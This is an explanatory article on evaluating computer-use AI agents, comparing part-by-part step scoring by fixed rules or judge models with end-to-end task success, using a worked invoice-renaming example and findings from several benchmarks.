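# Scoring an AI agent's actions part by part with a judge model, compared with end-to-end task success

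## What an agent's action consists of and the two ways to test it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer or phone through its screen, as a person does. It receives a screenshot and an instruction in ordinary language, and it returns an action, such as a click or some typed text. A program around the model carries out the action and sends back a new screenshot, and this repeats until the agent stops or runs out of steps. People who build or buy such an agent can test it in two main ways. They can compare its actions, one by one, with a recording of a person doing the task, or they can have the agent do the task on a working machine and check the result.

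### One step as a record

Suppose a user has a folder open with the file scan_004.pdf selected, and asks the agent to rename it invoice_march.pdf and email it to dana@example.com. A demonstrator, whose recorded work serves as the answer key, does this in six steps.

| Step | Purpose | Action type | Button | Coordinates | Text or key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make the file name editable | key press | – | – | F2 |
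| 2 | Enter the new name | type | – | – | invoice_march, then Enter |
| 3 | Open the file's menu | click | right | (412, 318) | – |
| 4 | Choose "Send by email" | click | left | (488, 540) | – |
| 5 | Fill in the address | type | – | – | dana@example.com |
| 6 | Send the message | click | left | (1204, 212) | – |

Many test sets append a final action that declares the task finished; leaving it out keeps the arithmetic short. The full record of step 3 also holds what the agent receives and what it writes for itself:

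| Field | Content at step 3 |
|---|---|
| Instruction (input) | Rename scan_004.pdf to invoice_march.pdf and email it to dana@example.com |
| Screenshot (input) | The folder window, now showing invoice_march.pdf |
| History (input) | Pressed F2; typed the new name |
| Reflection (output) | The new name is in place. The file's menu should offer a way to email it. |
| Action (output) | Click, right button, (412, 318), no text |

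An action's fields depend on its type. Among the twelve kinds of desktop action in *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a click takes a point and a button, typing takes a string, a hotkey takes a combination of keys, and waiting has no fields. *UI-TARS* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same clicks, drags, scrolls and typing on every device. It adds hotkeys and right-clicks for desktops, and long presses and the Back and Home buttons for phones.

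Only three of the six steps have coordinates, so coordinate accuracy on this task should be a fraction out of three. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) likewise scores location only on click steps. An agent that places one of the three clicks correctly scores 33%. An evaluator who also counts a step as correct when both the agent's coordinates and the reference coordinates are blank would report four out of six, or 67%, for the same agent.

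Developers also draw the line between type and argument in different places. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, the button is part of the action's name (left_click), whereas the OpenCUA list has a single click action with the button as an argument. Suppose the agent clicks exactly the right spot on the file at step 3 but wrongly uses the left button. The action has the right type under the OpenCUA list but the wrong type under Anthropic's naming, so action-type accuracy over the six steps is 100% by the first convention and 83% by the second.

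Current models further complicate testing by returning several actions at once. Anthropic's documentation and OpenAI's *Computer use* both describe responses that contain a batch of actions, which the developer's program runs in order. A recording with one reference action per screen covers only the first action in a batch, so the evaluator must split the batch or ask the agent for one action at a time.

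The computer never executes the reflection. In Anthropic's sample output, the model says it will open the browser and then issues a left click at (512, 742), and the developer's program executes only the click. Google's *Computer use* describes a similar field for its Gemini 3 models, which states the intent behind the chosen action. People read this text to follow or debug the agent. The agent may read it too. Qin and colleagues' agent keeps all its earlier thoughts in short-term memory, while the OpenCUA agents keep a brief statement of each past action, which takes less space.

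Text that comes before an action can also influence it. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Guides That Cause Actions*, trained models to produce web actions together with a one-sentence guide for a human user. Action accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.4% when they forced the model to start from the correct guide, and fell to 5.5% when they used a guide from another step. Most reflections state the next action less directly than a guide does, so they probably affect it less. Both kinds of text affect the computer only through the clicks and keystrokes that follow.

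### Offline and live evaluation

Offline evaluation uses the recording. For each of the six steps, the evaluator gives the agent the instruction, the recorded screen and the demonstrator's earlier actions, and asks for the next action. The evaluator then compares the agent's answer with the reference action, which is the one the demonstrator took, but does not execute the answer. If the agent left-clicks at step 3, the evaluator notes the error and moves on to the recorded screen for step 4, where the menu is open as if the agent had right-clicked.

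*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the assumptions behind testing on recorded screens: the screens do not react, the agent stays on the demonstrator's path, and the history it receives may lack its own reasoning. The paper proposes a halfway form called "semi-online" evaluation. It still uses recorded screens, but when the agent's action exactly matches the reference, the agent's own reasoning from that step is added to the history for later steps.

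In live evaluation, which papers often call "online", the agent uses a working machine, often a virtual one, with the file in its folder. If the agent left-clicks at step 3, the file is selected but no menu opens. The next screenshot shows this, and the agent may try again with a right click. When the agent stops, a program or a person checks whether the folder holds invoice_march.pdf and whether a message with that file went to the right address. The full sequence of screens and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory, and two successful trajectories can differ.

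The two tests differ because most screens allow more than one valid action. A valid action is any action that correctly advances the task from the current screen, whether or not the demonstrator chose it. At step 1, for example, the agent could right-click the file and pick "Rename" instead of pressing F2. *GUI-Libra* (2026) writes the set of valid actions on a screen *s* as *A\**(*s*) and points out that offline scoring credits only the one action in the set that the demonstrator picked. Rejecting a valid action, such as the right-click, is a false fail, and accepting a wrong action is a false pass.

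Some test designers record alternative valid actions to reduce false fails. AgentNetBench, the 100-task offline test that Wang and colleagues built for OpenCUA, has several hand-marked valid actions for each step. *ElderBench* (2026), a phone benchmark for agents that serve older adults, merges several demonstrations of each task into a graph and passes an agent if its actions lead to the graph's end point. Annotators can still record only the routes they think of.

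Scoring an agent's action by comparing it with a recorded one became established with phone data. *Android in the Wild* (2023) describes each action in its 715,142 demonstrations by type, touch point, lift point and typed text. It was released with code for "action matching", which the paper calls "cheaper and reproducible at the expense of accuracy". Zhang and Zhang (2023) used the same data in *You Only Look at Screens* and reported scores for the parts of an action as well as the overall score. Their agent chose the right action type 90% of the time and got the whole action right 74% of the time.

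### What each score counts

A component score covers one part of the action, such as its coordinates, and a composite score combines several component scores into one number. Evaluators can check whether each part is acceptable with a fixed rule, such as a maximum distance from the reference point, or with a judge model, a second AI model that grades the part.

Step success rate is the share of recorded steps at which the rule or judge accepts every executable part of the action. The reflection does not affect it. The earlier agent, which left-clicks at step 3 and otherwise agrees with the demonstrator, scores 6 out of 6 on action type, 2 out of 3 on button, 3 out of 3 on coordinates, and 3 out of 3 on text and keys when the button is a separate argument. Its step success rate is 5 out of 6, or 83%.

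With more than one task the evaluator has to choose an average. *Act2Intention* (2026) defines the rate as

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\mathbb{1}\left(\hat{a}_{i,t}=a^{*}_{i,t}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of tasks, *T*ᵢ is the number of steps in task *i*, and the last term is 1 when the agent's action matches the reference action and 0 otherwise. This takes the mean within each task first and then across tasks. Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, call it macro averaging and find it the prevailing custom; micro averaging pools all the steps. Add a two-step task on which the agent gets one step right. The macro average is (5/6 + 1/2) / 2, or 67%, and the micro average is 6/8, or 75%. Long tasks weigh more in the micro average.

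End-to-end task success is the share of tasks whose goal the agent achieves when it acts by itself from start to finish. Each task counts as one or zero, so an agent that renames a file but doesn't send the message the same task required scores zero. Only live evaluation can measure end-to-end success. Papers on offline tests sometimes report a "complete match" or "offline task success rate", which is the share of recordings on which the agent got every step right. Sager and colleagues treat that figure as a lower bound on true task success, since each recording shows one way to complete the task and there may be others.

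### Why evaluators want both

Offline scoring takes little compute and gives the same result each time. Gan and colleagues run a model through their whole test set in under one hour of GPU time, and their scores are identical on every run because they mark actions by fixed rules and have the model always choose its most likely output. In their preliminary live tests, the same commercial agent's scores differed by up to twenty points between two installations of one benchmark. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "reproducibility crisis" in computer-use benchmarks, whose varying machine and container set-ups confound measurements of an agent's speed. Live runs can also be slow. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktops, phones and the web, allows 300 steps of up to 180 seconds each on a single-platform task, so one attempt can take up to fifteen hours.

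A repeatable score can still be wrong, because a faulty answer key produces the same faulty score every time. Gan and colleagues had three judge models re-examine 465 steps in their recordings that had already been flagged as suspicious. The panel moved 225 labels to a different screen element and confirmed only 54, though the error rate over all steps must be lower than that sample suggests. Using a judge model to mark the actions also makes the score less repeatable, since judge models can change their verdicts between runs.

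Evaluators also want to know what went wrong. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *OSWorld-Pro* that a check of the final result gives zero both to an agent that fails at its first subgoal and to one that fails at its ninth, and that typing errors and clicking errors need different fixes. They have people and judge models label each step of the agent's trajectory by the subgoal it serves and whether it makes progress, without using reference actions. Diagnosis therefore requires judging individual steps, but not necessarily against recorded reference actions.

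The user in the example, however, wants an email sent. If the agent gets the first five steps right and then clicks beside the "Send" button, its step success rate is 83%, but Dana doesn't receive the invoice. Sager and colleagues recommend task success as the primary measure because a single error in a long trajectory barely lowers a step-level average but can make the task fail.

Current agents' task success also varies widely by benchmark and operating system. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), by July 2026 the best agents had passed 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard set of desktop tasks, putting them above the human baseline. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, the best configuration fully completed 20.6% of tasks. In *OS-Omni* (November 2026), all three frontier models beat the human rate of 74.6% on Linux, but on iOS the best model trailed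 people by 33.5 points.

### Measuring how far a judge agrees with people

An evaluator compares a judge model's marks with a person's before relying on them. For example, the person and the judge model might each accept or reject the agent's action at the same 100 steps.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 8 (false passes) | 84 |
| Judge rejects | 4 (false fails) | 12 | 16 |
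| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of steps on which the two agree: (76 + 12) / 100, or 0.88. Precision asks how many of the judge's acceptances the person shares, 76 out of 84, or 0.90. Recall asks how many of the person's acceptances the judge found, 76 out of 80, or 0.95. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either of them is low; here it is 0.93. (Some papers also apply F1 to typed text, where it counts the words that two strings share.)

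All four figures make the judge look better than it is, because most steps in the sample are good ones. The judge did worse on rejections. It caught 12 of the 20 steps that the person rejected, a recall of 0.60, and 12 of its 16 rejections were right, a precision of 0.75, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for acceptances and the F1 for rejections, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Here it is 0.80.

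Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two markers would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.88, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each marker kept their own acceptance rate but assigned marks at random. Both would accept 0.84 × 0.80 of the steps and both would reject 0.16 × 0.20, so *p*ₑ is 0.704. Kappa is then 0.176 / 0.296, or 0.59. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

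A judge that accepts everything, without looking, makes the differences between these measures plain:

| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Precision (accept) | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Recall (accept) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| F1 (accept) | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.00 |

None of these measures shows directly whether the judge is too lenient overall, so the evaluator also compares step success rates. The judge would report 84% where the person finds 80%. The gap is only four points, even though the two disagree on twelve steps, because false passes and false fails partly cancel out.

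Agreement between two people suggests how well a judge model could do. For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues compared two people's independent labels of the same steps and found a kappa of 0.987 on which subgoal a step targets, 0.940 on whether the step completes it, 0.869 on whether it makes progress, and 0.847 on whether the subgoal is feasible. People agree less on questions that are a matter of judgement, so a judge model's score on such a question should be compared with the lower human figure.

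## Comparing each part with the reference by fixed rules

A short program can score most parts of an action by splitting the agent's answer into fields and applying one rule to each. The rules differ between papers, and the differences are often large enough to change how a step is judged. Several of the rules below come from training, where developers reward an agent for reproducing recorded steps, but they work the same way in a test.

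### Action type and button

Evaluators usually check the action type first and require an exact match. In *MAGA* (2026), which merges separate phone, desktop and web agents into one model, an answer fails if the scoring program cannot parse it or if its type differs from the reference. The program compares the other fields only when the types match, because a typing action has no coordinates to compare with a click's.

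This order affects how to read the scores for the other fields. On 900 held-out steps, the smaller *MAGA* model got 42.2% entirely right before training, chose the wrong type on 30.9%, and chose the right type with a wrong argument on 26.9%. After training, the figures were 63.2%, 14.6% and 22.2%. Among the steps with the right type, the share with every argument right rose from 61% to 74%. The fall in argument errors across all steps, from 26.9% to 22.2%, understates this improvement because more steps had the right type after training. A report of coordinate accuracy should therefore state whether it covers all clicks or only those where the agent chose the right type.

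A wrong action type can mask correct reasoning about where to click. The same researchers corrected the type of 136 actions and had the model fill in the arguments again from its original reasoning. The new arguments were right for 68.4% of the actions.

*UI-Copilot* (Lu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ignores capitalization when comparing system buttons such as Home and Back. The same rule would treat "Right" and "right" as equal at step 3 of the invoice task. *MAGA* removes surrounding spaces from key combinations and then requires an exact match. Read literally, this rule fails "Ctrl+C" against "ctrl+c". Converting both answers to one spelling before comparing them avoids this.

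### Coordinates

An evaluator can measure the distance between the agent's click and the reference point, or check whether the click falls inside the target's bounding box, the rectangle that the button or other element occupies. Measuring distance requires only the demonstrator's click, while checking the box also requires a record of the screen's layout.

Distance limits vary widely. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* allows 14% of the screen width in its location score, *MAGA* allows 7% of the shorter side of the screen, and *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (Chai, Kong and colleagues, 2026) allows 5% of the width and height. *See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) also uses 14% for general phone tasks, but first rescales both axes to 0–1,000. On a phone screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, its limit is therefore 151 pixels horizontally and 336 vertically, whereas a limit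 of 14% of the width is 151 pixels in every direction.

*GoClick* (2026) accepts a click only inside the reference box. Other evaluators use both the box and distance. In one results table, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* scores location by distance and step success by the box, so the same click can pass on one measure and fail on the other. Lu and colleagues accept a click that falls inside an enlarged box or close enough to the reference point, and Wu and colleagues use distance when a click misses the box.

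In step 4 of the invoice task, the demonstrator clicked "Send by email" at (488, 540). On a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen with menu entries 30 pixels high, an agent that clicked at (488, 600) would be 60 pixels too low.

| Rule | Limit on this screen | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Within 14% of the screen width | 269 pixels | Accept |
| Within 7% of the shorter side | 76 pixels | Accept |
| Within 5% of the width and height | 96 pixels across, 54 pixels up or down | Reject |
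| Inside the bounding box | 15 pixels above or below the entry's centre | Reject |

The click lands two entries below the target. If the entry it lands on is "Delete", the two looser rules give the agent credit for deleting the invoice. A rule that accepts any click inside the box or within a distance of 14% would also give credit, because the click misses the box but is within that distance.

Distance rules can also reject clicks that work. If the demonstrator clicked near the right end of a search bar 1,000 pixels wide and the agent clicks near the left end, the agent fails under all three distance rules. The box rule correctly accepts the click if the box is accurate. Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that automated methods often produce misaligned boxes, and they had people draw the boxes by hand for *CUA-Suite*, a collection of recorded desktop demonstrations.

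A generous limit can accept clicks that miss small targets such as on/off switches. Wu and colleagues built a test of 8,184 phone instructions to turn settings on or off, including some where the agent should leave the switch alone. They considered 14% "overly permissive" for this test because a click can fall within that distance and still fail to move the switch. They cut the limit to 4% for these instructions and kept 14% for general tasks. On the phone screen above, this reduces the vertical allowance from 336 pixels to 96. In a settings list with rows 200 pixels high, the 336-pixel allowance would accept a click on the switch directly above or below the target.

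Under the stricter limit, many agents that correctly chose to click still missed the target. Qwen-2-VL-72B, the best model without special training for the test, chose to click in 96.2% of the cases that called for it but hit the switch in only 53.9%. Where reliable boxes are available, checking whether the click falls inside the target's box is the better rule. Otherwise, the distance limit should depend on the target's size.

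### Typed text

The strictest common rule for text is an exact match, usually after some tidying. Wu and colleagues convert both strings to lower case and remove spaces at either end. A looser rule, which *GoClick* describes for the phone benchmark AndroidControl, accepts the text if its word-level F1 score is above 0.5. *MAGA* accepts either an exact match or an F1 above 0.5. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{c}{n_{\text{agent}}}, \qquad R = \frac{c}{n_{\text{reference}}}$$

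where *c* is the number of words the two strings share, and the two *n* terms are the numbers of words in the agent's text and in the reference. Suppose the reference is "invoice for March 250 dollars" and the agent types "March invoice 2500 dollars". They share "March", "invoice" and "dollars", so *P* is 3/4, *R* is 3/5, and F1 is 0.67. The text passes, although the amount is ten times too large. The formula gives the amount the same weight as "for", and it ignores word order.

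The rule is stricter for entries with fewer words. "15 March" scores exactly 0.5 against a reference of "14 March" and fails, but if both strings also include the year, the score rises to 0.67 and the wrong date passes. An email address has no spaces, so it counts as one word and any typing error reduces F1 to zero.

Exact matching rejects acceptable messages that are worded differently from the reference. For example, it rejects "Hi Dana, the invoice is attached" if the demonstrator wrote "Dana, here is the invoice". It suits amounts, dates, addresses and file names, where a single wrong character matters. Free prose needs a looser rule or a judge that can compare meanings.

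App names can't always be matched exactly because the reference data can be inconsistent. Wu and colleagues found an AndroidControl step where the app is "Flipsnack" in the reference action but "flipsnack magazine app" in the written instruction. They accept an app name if it contains the reference name or the reference name contains it, so "Mail" would also be accepted for "Gmail".

Chai and colleagues go furthest and ignore the content of typed text. They use this rule in training to group an agent's sampled actions and to reward those that match an expert's, arguing that small differences in wording do not reflect a different decision. But the agent then earns the same reward for that step whether it types Dana's address or someone else's.

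### Scrolls and drags

Most evaluators score a scroll by its direction alone. Lu and colleagues infer the direction from the start and end points of the agent's swipe. *Don't Act Blindly* (2026) reports scroll accuracy between 68% and 81% for the models it tested on AndroidControl, and attributes these high scores to the tolerance for imprecise coordinates. Three of the models scored between 27.4% and 45.3% on clicks. A direction rule does not check how far the agent scrolls, so an agent that scrolls well past its target still passes. The evaluator also needs to check that "down" means the same thing in the agent's output and the reference, because on a phone the finger moves up to bring lower content into view.

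For drags, *MAGA* requires each endpoint to be within 14% of the screen's shorter side of the reference endpoint, twice its limit for clicks. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, each endpoint can be off by 151 pixels, so a drag that drops a file into the wrong folder can still pass.

### What a person accepts and a distance rule rejects

Nayak and colleagues scored an agent by distance and then had people judge its actions. The agent was OpenCUA-32B, one of the models Wang and colleagues trained. At each step, its history contained the demonstrator's last five actions. The researchers filtered the recorded frames to make the mouse pointer less likely to reveal the answer.

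The automated test covered 256 tasks in 87 desktop applications and produced 1,999 predictions with coordinates. Of these, 22.0% fell within 20 pixels of the reference and 37.7% within 50. The median distance from the reference was 97 pixels, while the mean was 274 because some clicks landed in a different part of the window.

These distances do not show whether a click worked. As the researchers point out, a click 30 pixels from the reference may still hit the right button, while one 10 pixels away may hit its neighbour. They therefore had 49 tasks of varied length, totalling 576 steps, checked by hand. At each step an annotator judged whether the coordinates hit the intended element and whether the action type and arguments matched the intended interaction. A step counted as correct only if the action was right and any coordinates it needed were also right. When dragging or typing took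 several steps, the annotator judged whether the steps together had the intended effect.

| What the annotators judged | Steps | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type and arguments, all steps | 576 | 495 | 85.9% |
| Location, steps with coordinates | 372 | 195 | 52.4% |
| Whole step, steps without coordinates | 204 | 138 | 67.6% |
| Whole step, all steps | 576 | 332 | 57.6% |

The annotators accepted the click location 52.4% of the time, while the 50-pixel rule accepted it 37.7% of the time. The two samples differ, so the gap does not measure the rule's error exactly, but many clicks landing far from the reference point and still on large buttons would produce such a gap.

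Nayak and colleagues conclude that the agent often chooses the right action but fails to find the right place on the screen. Their counts support this for mouse actions. Subtracting the steps without coordinates leaves 372 steps. The agent chose the right action in 357 of them (96%), but the right location in only about half. On keyboard steps, however, it chose the wrong action about a third of the time. The automated score misses those errors because it leaves out keyboard steps, whose correctness depends on the state of the application.

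The human check also compares the agent's action with what the demonstrator intended. It corrects errors about where a click landed, but it can still fail an agent that takes a different valid route.

### Errors in the answer key

AndroidControl contains 15,283 demonstrations in 833 phone apps, and many papers report scores on it. *GUI-Libra* reports that roughly 20% of the dataset's action types and coordinates contain errors. The paper corrects the labels to make AndroidControl-v2 and tests agents on 398 filtered samples from it.

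If a fifth of the steps have a wrong reference action, an agent that always acts correctly scores about 80%. Lu and colleagues list a step success rate of 72.5% on AndroidControl for UI-TARS-7B, a version of Qin and colleagues' agent. If that agent never matched a wrong reference action, it would have been right on about 91% of the steps with a correct one. It probably did match some wrong ones, because its training data included AndroidControl demonstrations, which are likely to contain the same kinds of error.

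The test of on/off switches gives clearer evidence that agents can learn the errors in a key. Wu and colleagues had two AI models label whether each switch was on or off and kept the cases where the models agreed. A manual check of 200 of these labels found 91% correct. They then trained four agents on data labelled the same way. On the test portion, all four matched the key's choice between clicking and stopping about 96% of the time. An agent that read every switch correctly would have matched it only about 91% of the time, so the trained agents must have reproduced some of the key's mistakes and scored higher than a more accurate agent would have.

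*AndroidControl-Curated* (2025), another corrected version, describes three faults in the original: vague task descriptions, steps with several valid actions, and labels that contradict the screen. It compares models on the original key with distance matching, on the same key with box matching, and on the corrected key with box matching, which separates the effect of the matching rule from that of the labels. The paper overstates its result when it concludes that benchmark quality, more than model design, had held back the practical use of phone agents. Correcting the key can show that an agent was better than its score, but the agent still makes just as many mistakes on a real phone.

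Some references are inconsistent without being wrong. *A3* (2025), a live test of phone agents, found many cases where an agent began typing before selecting the text field. The paper suggests that the training demonstrations may be the cause, because annotators sometimes click a field before typing and sometimes skip the click when the app has already selected the field. In an offline test, an agent that follows one habit fails wherever the demonstrator followed the other.

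### Accepting more than one route

At step 1 of the invoice task, an evaluator can credit both F2 and the right-click route to "Rename" by listing both as accepted actions. AgentNetBench uses this approach.

A list of accepted actions corrects the score for that step but doesn't change the next recorded screen, which still shows the file name ready for editing. An agent that right-clicked never sees the menu it tried to open, so the evaluation doesn't test whether it could have found "Rename" there.

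A task graph, like the ones in *ElderBench*, can solve this by storing the screens from several demonstrations. Each point in the graph is a screen, and each arrow is an accepted action that leads to another screen. From the folder window, the F2 arrow leads straight to the editable file name. The right-click arrow leads to the menu, where clicking "Rename" leads to the same editable name. On either route, the agent sees the screen that its own action would have produced.

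The right-click route takes seven steps, one more than the demonstrator's route. Dividing by the demonstrator's six steps would give an agent that completes all seven a score above 100%, so the evaluator has to divide by the number of steps in the route the agent took. *ElderBench* avoids the problem by checking only whether the agent reaches the end of the graph.

A task graph rejects routes that nobody recorded, and it can also produce false passes if the designer merges screens that look alike but differ in a way that matters. The folder window looks almost the same before and after the renaming. If the designer treats the two as one screen, the graph contains a route that skips the renaming, so an agent that emails scan_004.pdf to Dana without renaming it will pass.

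### Actions that an agent cannot produce

Agents also differ in the actions they can take. AndroidControl has an action that opens an app by name, which an agent limited to taps, swipes and typing cannot produce. The evaluation software can count steps that call for this action as failures or leave them out. It can also convert every agent's output to one format before marking it, as Wu and colleagues do. Conversion handles different action names and coordinate scales, but it cannot supply an action that the agent lacks.

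Wu and colleagues counted 608 steps that open an app by name among the 9,987 steps in the AndroidControl test set. Suppose an agent without that action gets 6,500 of the other steps right. Its step success rate is 65.1% if the evaluator counts the 608 steps as failures and 69.3% if the evaluator leaves them out. The higher figure measures how well the agent uses the actions it has. The lower one is fairer for comparing the agent with others that can open apps by name, although it still penalises an agent that would have reached the app by tapping its icon.

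Leaving steps out can also lower a score. In the *CUA-Suite* human check, the agent scored 57.6%. Without the keyboard steps, it would have scored 52.2%, since 194 of the 372 steps with coordinates were entirely correct.

Papers that use the same benchmark do not always count the same steps. Clicks make up about 62% of the AndroidControl test steps in *Don't Act Blindly*, but 51% in Wu and colleagues' count. Removing the 1,543 steps that declare a task finished would raise the 51% to 60%, so counting those steps may explain most of the difference.

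The scores can also conflict. *Don't Act Blindly* reports that UI-TARS-7B scored 45.3% on clicks. Even if the agent got every other step right, its overall score could not exceed 66%, yet Lu and colleagues report 72.5% for the same model and benchmark. The two figures must come from different test conditions, such as different matching rules, prompts or sets of steps. Readers can compare step scores from different papers only if each paper states its matching rules, how many steps of each type it counted, and which steps it left out.

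## Asking a judge model to score the parts

Fixed rules reject some correct answers only because the agent worded them differently from the demonstrator. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents*, while training a model that simplifies web pages for agents. To find the most helpful version of a page, they counted how many agents chose the recorded next action after reading each version. Some actions, such as sending the user a message, have too many acceptable wordings for a program to match, so they had GPT-4o do the matching.

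The prompt gives the judge the reference action and the predicted action as two lines of text, with instructions to decide whether they mean the same thing. In its worked examples, a click with no button named counts as the same as a left click on the same element. The message "30%" counts as the same as a full sentence giving 30% as the share of pending orders, but "$25" does not match a sentence giving the value as $29. The judge writes a short comment and then a 1 or a 0. The printed prompt mistakenly lists the two equivalent clicks under the score of 0 as well, which gives the judge conflicting guidance.

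A programmer could handle the click by treating a missing button as "left", but the messages are harder. The "30%" sentence has twelve words and shares one with the short answer, so its word-level F1 score is 0.15, below the usual threshold of 0.5. A judge model that scores by meaning should accept the sentence.

### Comparing the action with the reference

Lee and colleagues show their judge neither the screen nor the task, which limits what it can catch. In step 2 of the invoice task, the agent might type invoice_march.pdf where the demonstrator typed invoice_march. A judge that sees only the two strings may well accept them as the same name. But many file managers highlight only the part before ".pdf" for editing, so the agent's text would produce invoice_march.pdf.pdf, and the judge would need the screenshot to notice the error.

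*UI-Oceanus* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives its judge a reference action. The judge passes a predicted action if it targets the same visual element as the reference and has a consistent action type. It accepts synonyms, such as "Confirm" for "Submit", and descriptions that identify an element by its position. But the task is a special case, in which a model is given the screens before and after an action and has to work out what the user did. The recorded action is the right answer because it has already happened, whereas an agent choosing its next action may have several right answers.

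A reference action makes the judge's work easier, since it can compare two actions without knowing how to do the task, but it can also lead the judge to reject valid alternatives. *OS-Kairos* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a phone agent that asks for help when it is unsure. To train it, GPT-4o scored actions from 1 to 5 on how likely they were to achieve the current goal. The scoring prompt gives a "teacher action" as an example of full marks and limits the score to 3 if the agent's action is of a different type. Only a 5 counts as correct. Under this prompt, an agent that right-clicks the file to rename it cannot pass if the teacher pressed F2, even if the judge is certain that the right-click would work. For newly collected tasks, GPT-4o also wrote the teacher action, so a mistake by GPT-4o could count against an agent that avoided it.

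Agents often depart from the recorded action. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to each propose five different actions at 339 recorded steps in Microsoft Office. At 34% to 47% of the steps, depending on the agent, none of the five matched the recording. The researchers attribute this to the quality of the proposals. But some of the proposals may have been valid, because Office often offers the same command through a toolbar, a menu and a keyboard shortcut. A program did the matching in this test, but a judge told to require equivalence to the recorded action would also miss valid alternatives.

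### Judging without a reference

The alternative is to ask whether the action would work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FocusMem*, use such a judge to test a memory system for web agents. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the task, the recent history, the current screenshot, the list of allowed actions and one candidate action. It does not learn which system produced the action. The action is valid if it meets four conditions:

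- it follows the required format
- it targets something visible on the screen
- it fits the state of the screen and the constraints of the task
- it is a reasonable step towards completing the task

The judge's prompt allows for more than one valid action, so both F2 and the right-click could pass on the first step of the invoice task. The judge must reject any action that has already failed to change the page and any final answer that the screen does not support.

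This judge has to solve the step itself. If it fails to identify F2 as the key that renames a file, it may reject the demonstrator's own action. It can also accept a plausible mistake. At step 3, a left click on the file has the right format, targets a visible object and conflicts with nothing on the screen. Only the fourth condition rules it out, and to apply that condition the judge must predict that a left click will not open the menu. A judge that is no better at the task than the agent may make the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues tell the judge to reject whenever it is "genuinely uncertain", which should reduce false passes but increase false fails.

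*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge model to select good steps from recordings of an OpenAI agent for training smaller agents. Before scoring a step, the judge, o4-mini, describes the screen, restates the proposed action in words and considers whether it helps. It then suggests three other actions and predicts what each would do. The proposed action loses marks if one of them is strictly better, for example if the agent proposes scrolling down when the answer is already in view. The final score runs from 0, for an irreversible error or certain failure, to 10, for a clearly helpful action with no better alternative.

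This is a stricter test than validity. He and colleagues applied it to 13,338 attempts that another model, GPT-4o, had marked as successful. Of about 97,000 steps, only 46,000 scored above the pass mark of 5. An evaluator using this judge would therefore report a step success rate of about 47% for an agent on tasks it had completed.

A model trained only on the 46,000 passing steps completed an average of 39.6% of tasks across ten websites, compared with 29.9% for a model trained on all 97,000 steps. This supports using the judge to choose training data, but some rejected steps may have been correct, since a slow route can still reach the goal. An evaluator measuring step success rate should therefore score whether an action works separately from how efficient it is.

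A compromise is to show the judge the reference and describe it as one acceptable action among several. This gives the judge a hint about the task, but it may still treat the reference as the only right answer. An evaluator can test for this by having the judge mark the same steps with and without the reference, and having a person check the steps where the verdict changed. If most of the changes are from correct acceptances to rejections, the reference is making the judge less accurate. The sample should include plenty of steps where the agent and the demonstrator chose different actions, because the verdicts will rarely differ elsewhere.

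### Showing the judge where a click landed

A judge cannot assess a click at (488, 600) unless it can find that point on the screen, and the coordinates may not be in pixels. Among the models in *UI-Oceanus*, the Qwen2.5-VL series gives positions in pixels, while the Qwen3-VL series uses a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, (412, 318) on the second scale is the pixel (791, 343), far from the file at pixel (412, 318). The evaluator's program should convert all coordinates to one scale before the judge sees them.

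Cheng and colleagues give their judge the coordinates as text, along with the screenshot and a list of on-screen items with their positions. They instruct the judge to deduct points for "significant" differences from the teacher's coordinates but set no limit. The judge, a language model, therefore has to do arithmetic that a program does exactly. The method also shares a weakness with distance rules, which is that it ignores the size of the target.

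Drawing the point on the screenshot lets the judge assess it by sight. He and colleagues mark the actions on the screenshots and add an enlarged crop centred on the target of the latest action. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) provide indirect evidence that this kind of help works. In *GUI Action Narrator*, they asked models to describe actions in screen recordings. They drew a green box around the mouse pointer, added a close-up of the area, and picked out the frames just before and after the action. Both open and commercial models improved markedly. But the models were describing actions rather than judging them, and the frame selection may account for part of the gain, so the result does not show how much a drawn point would help a judge.

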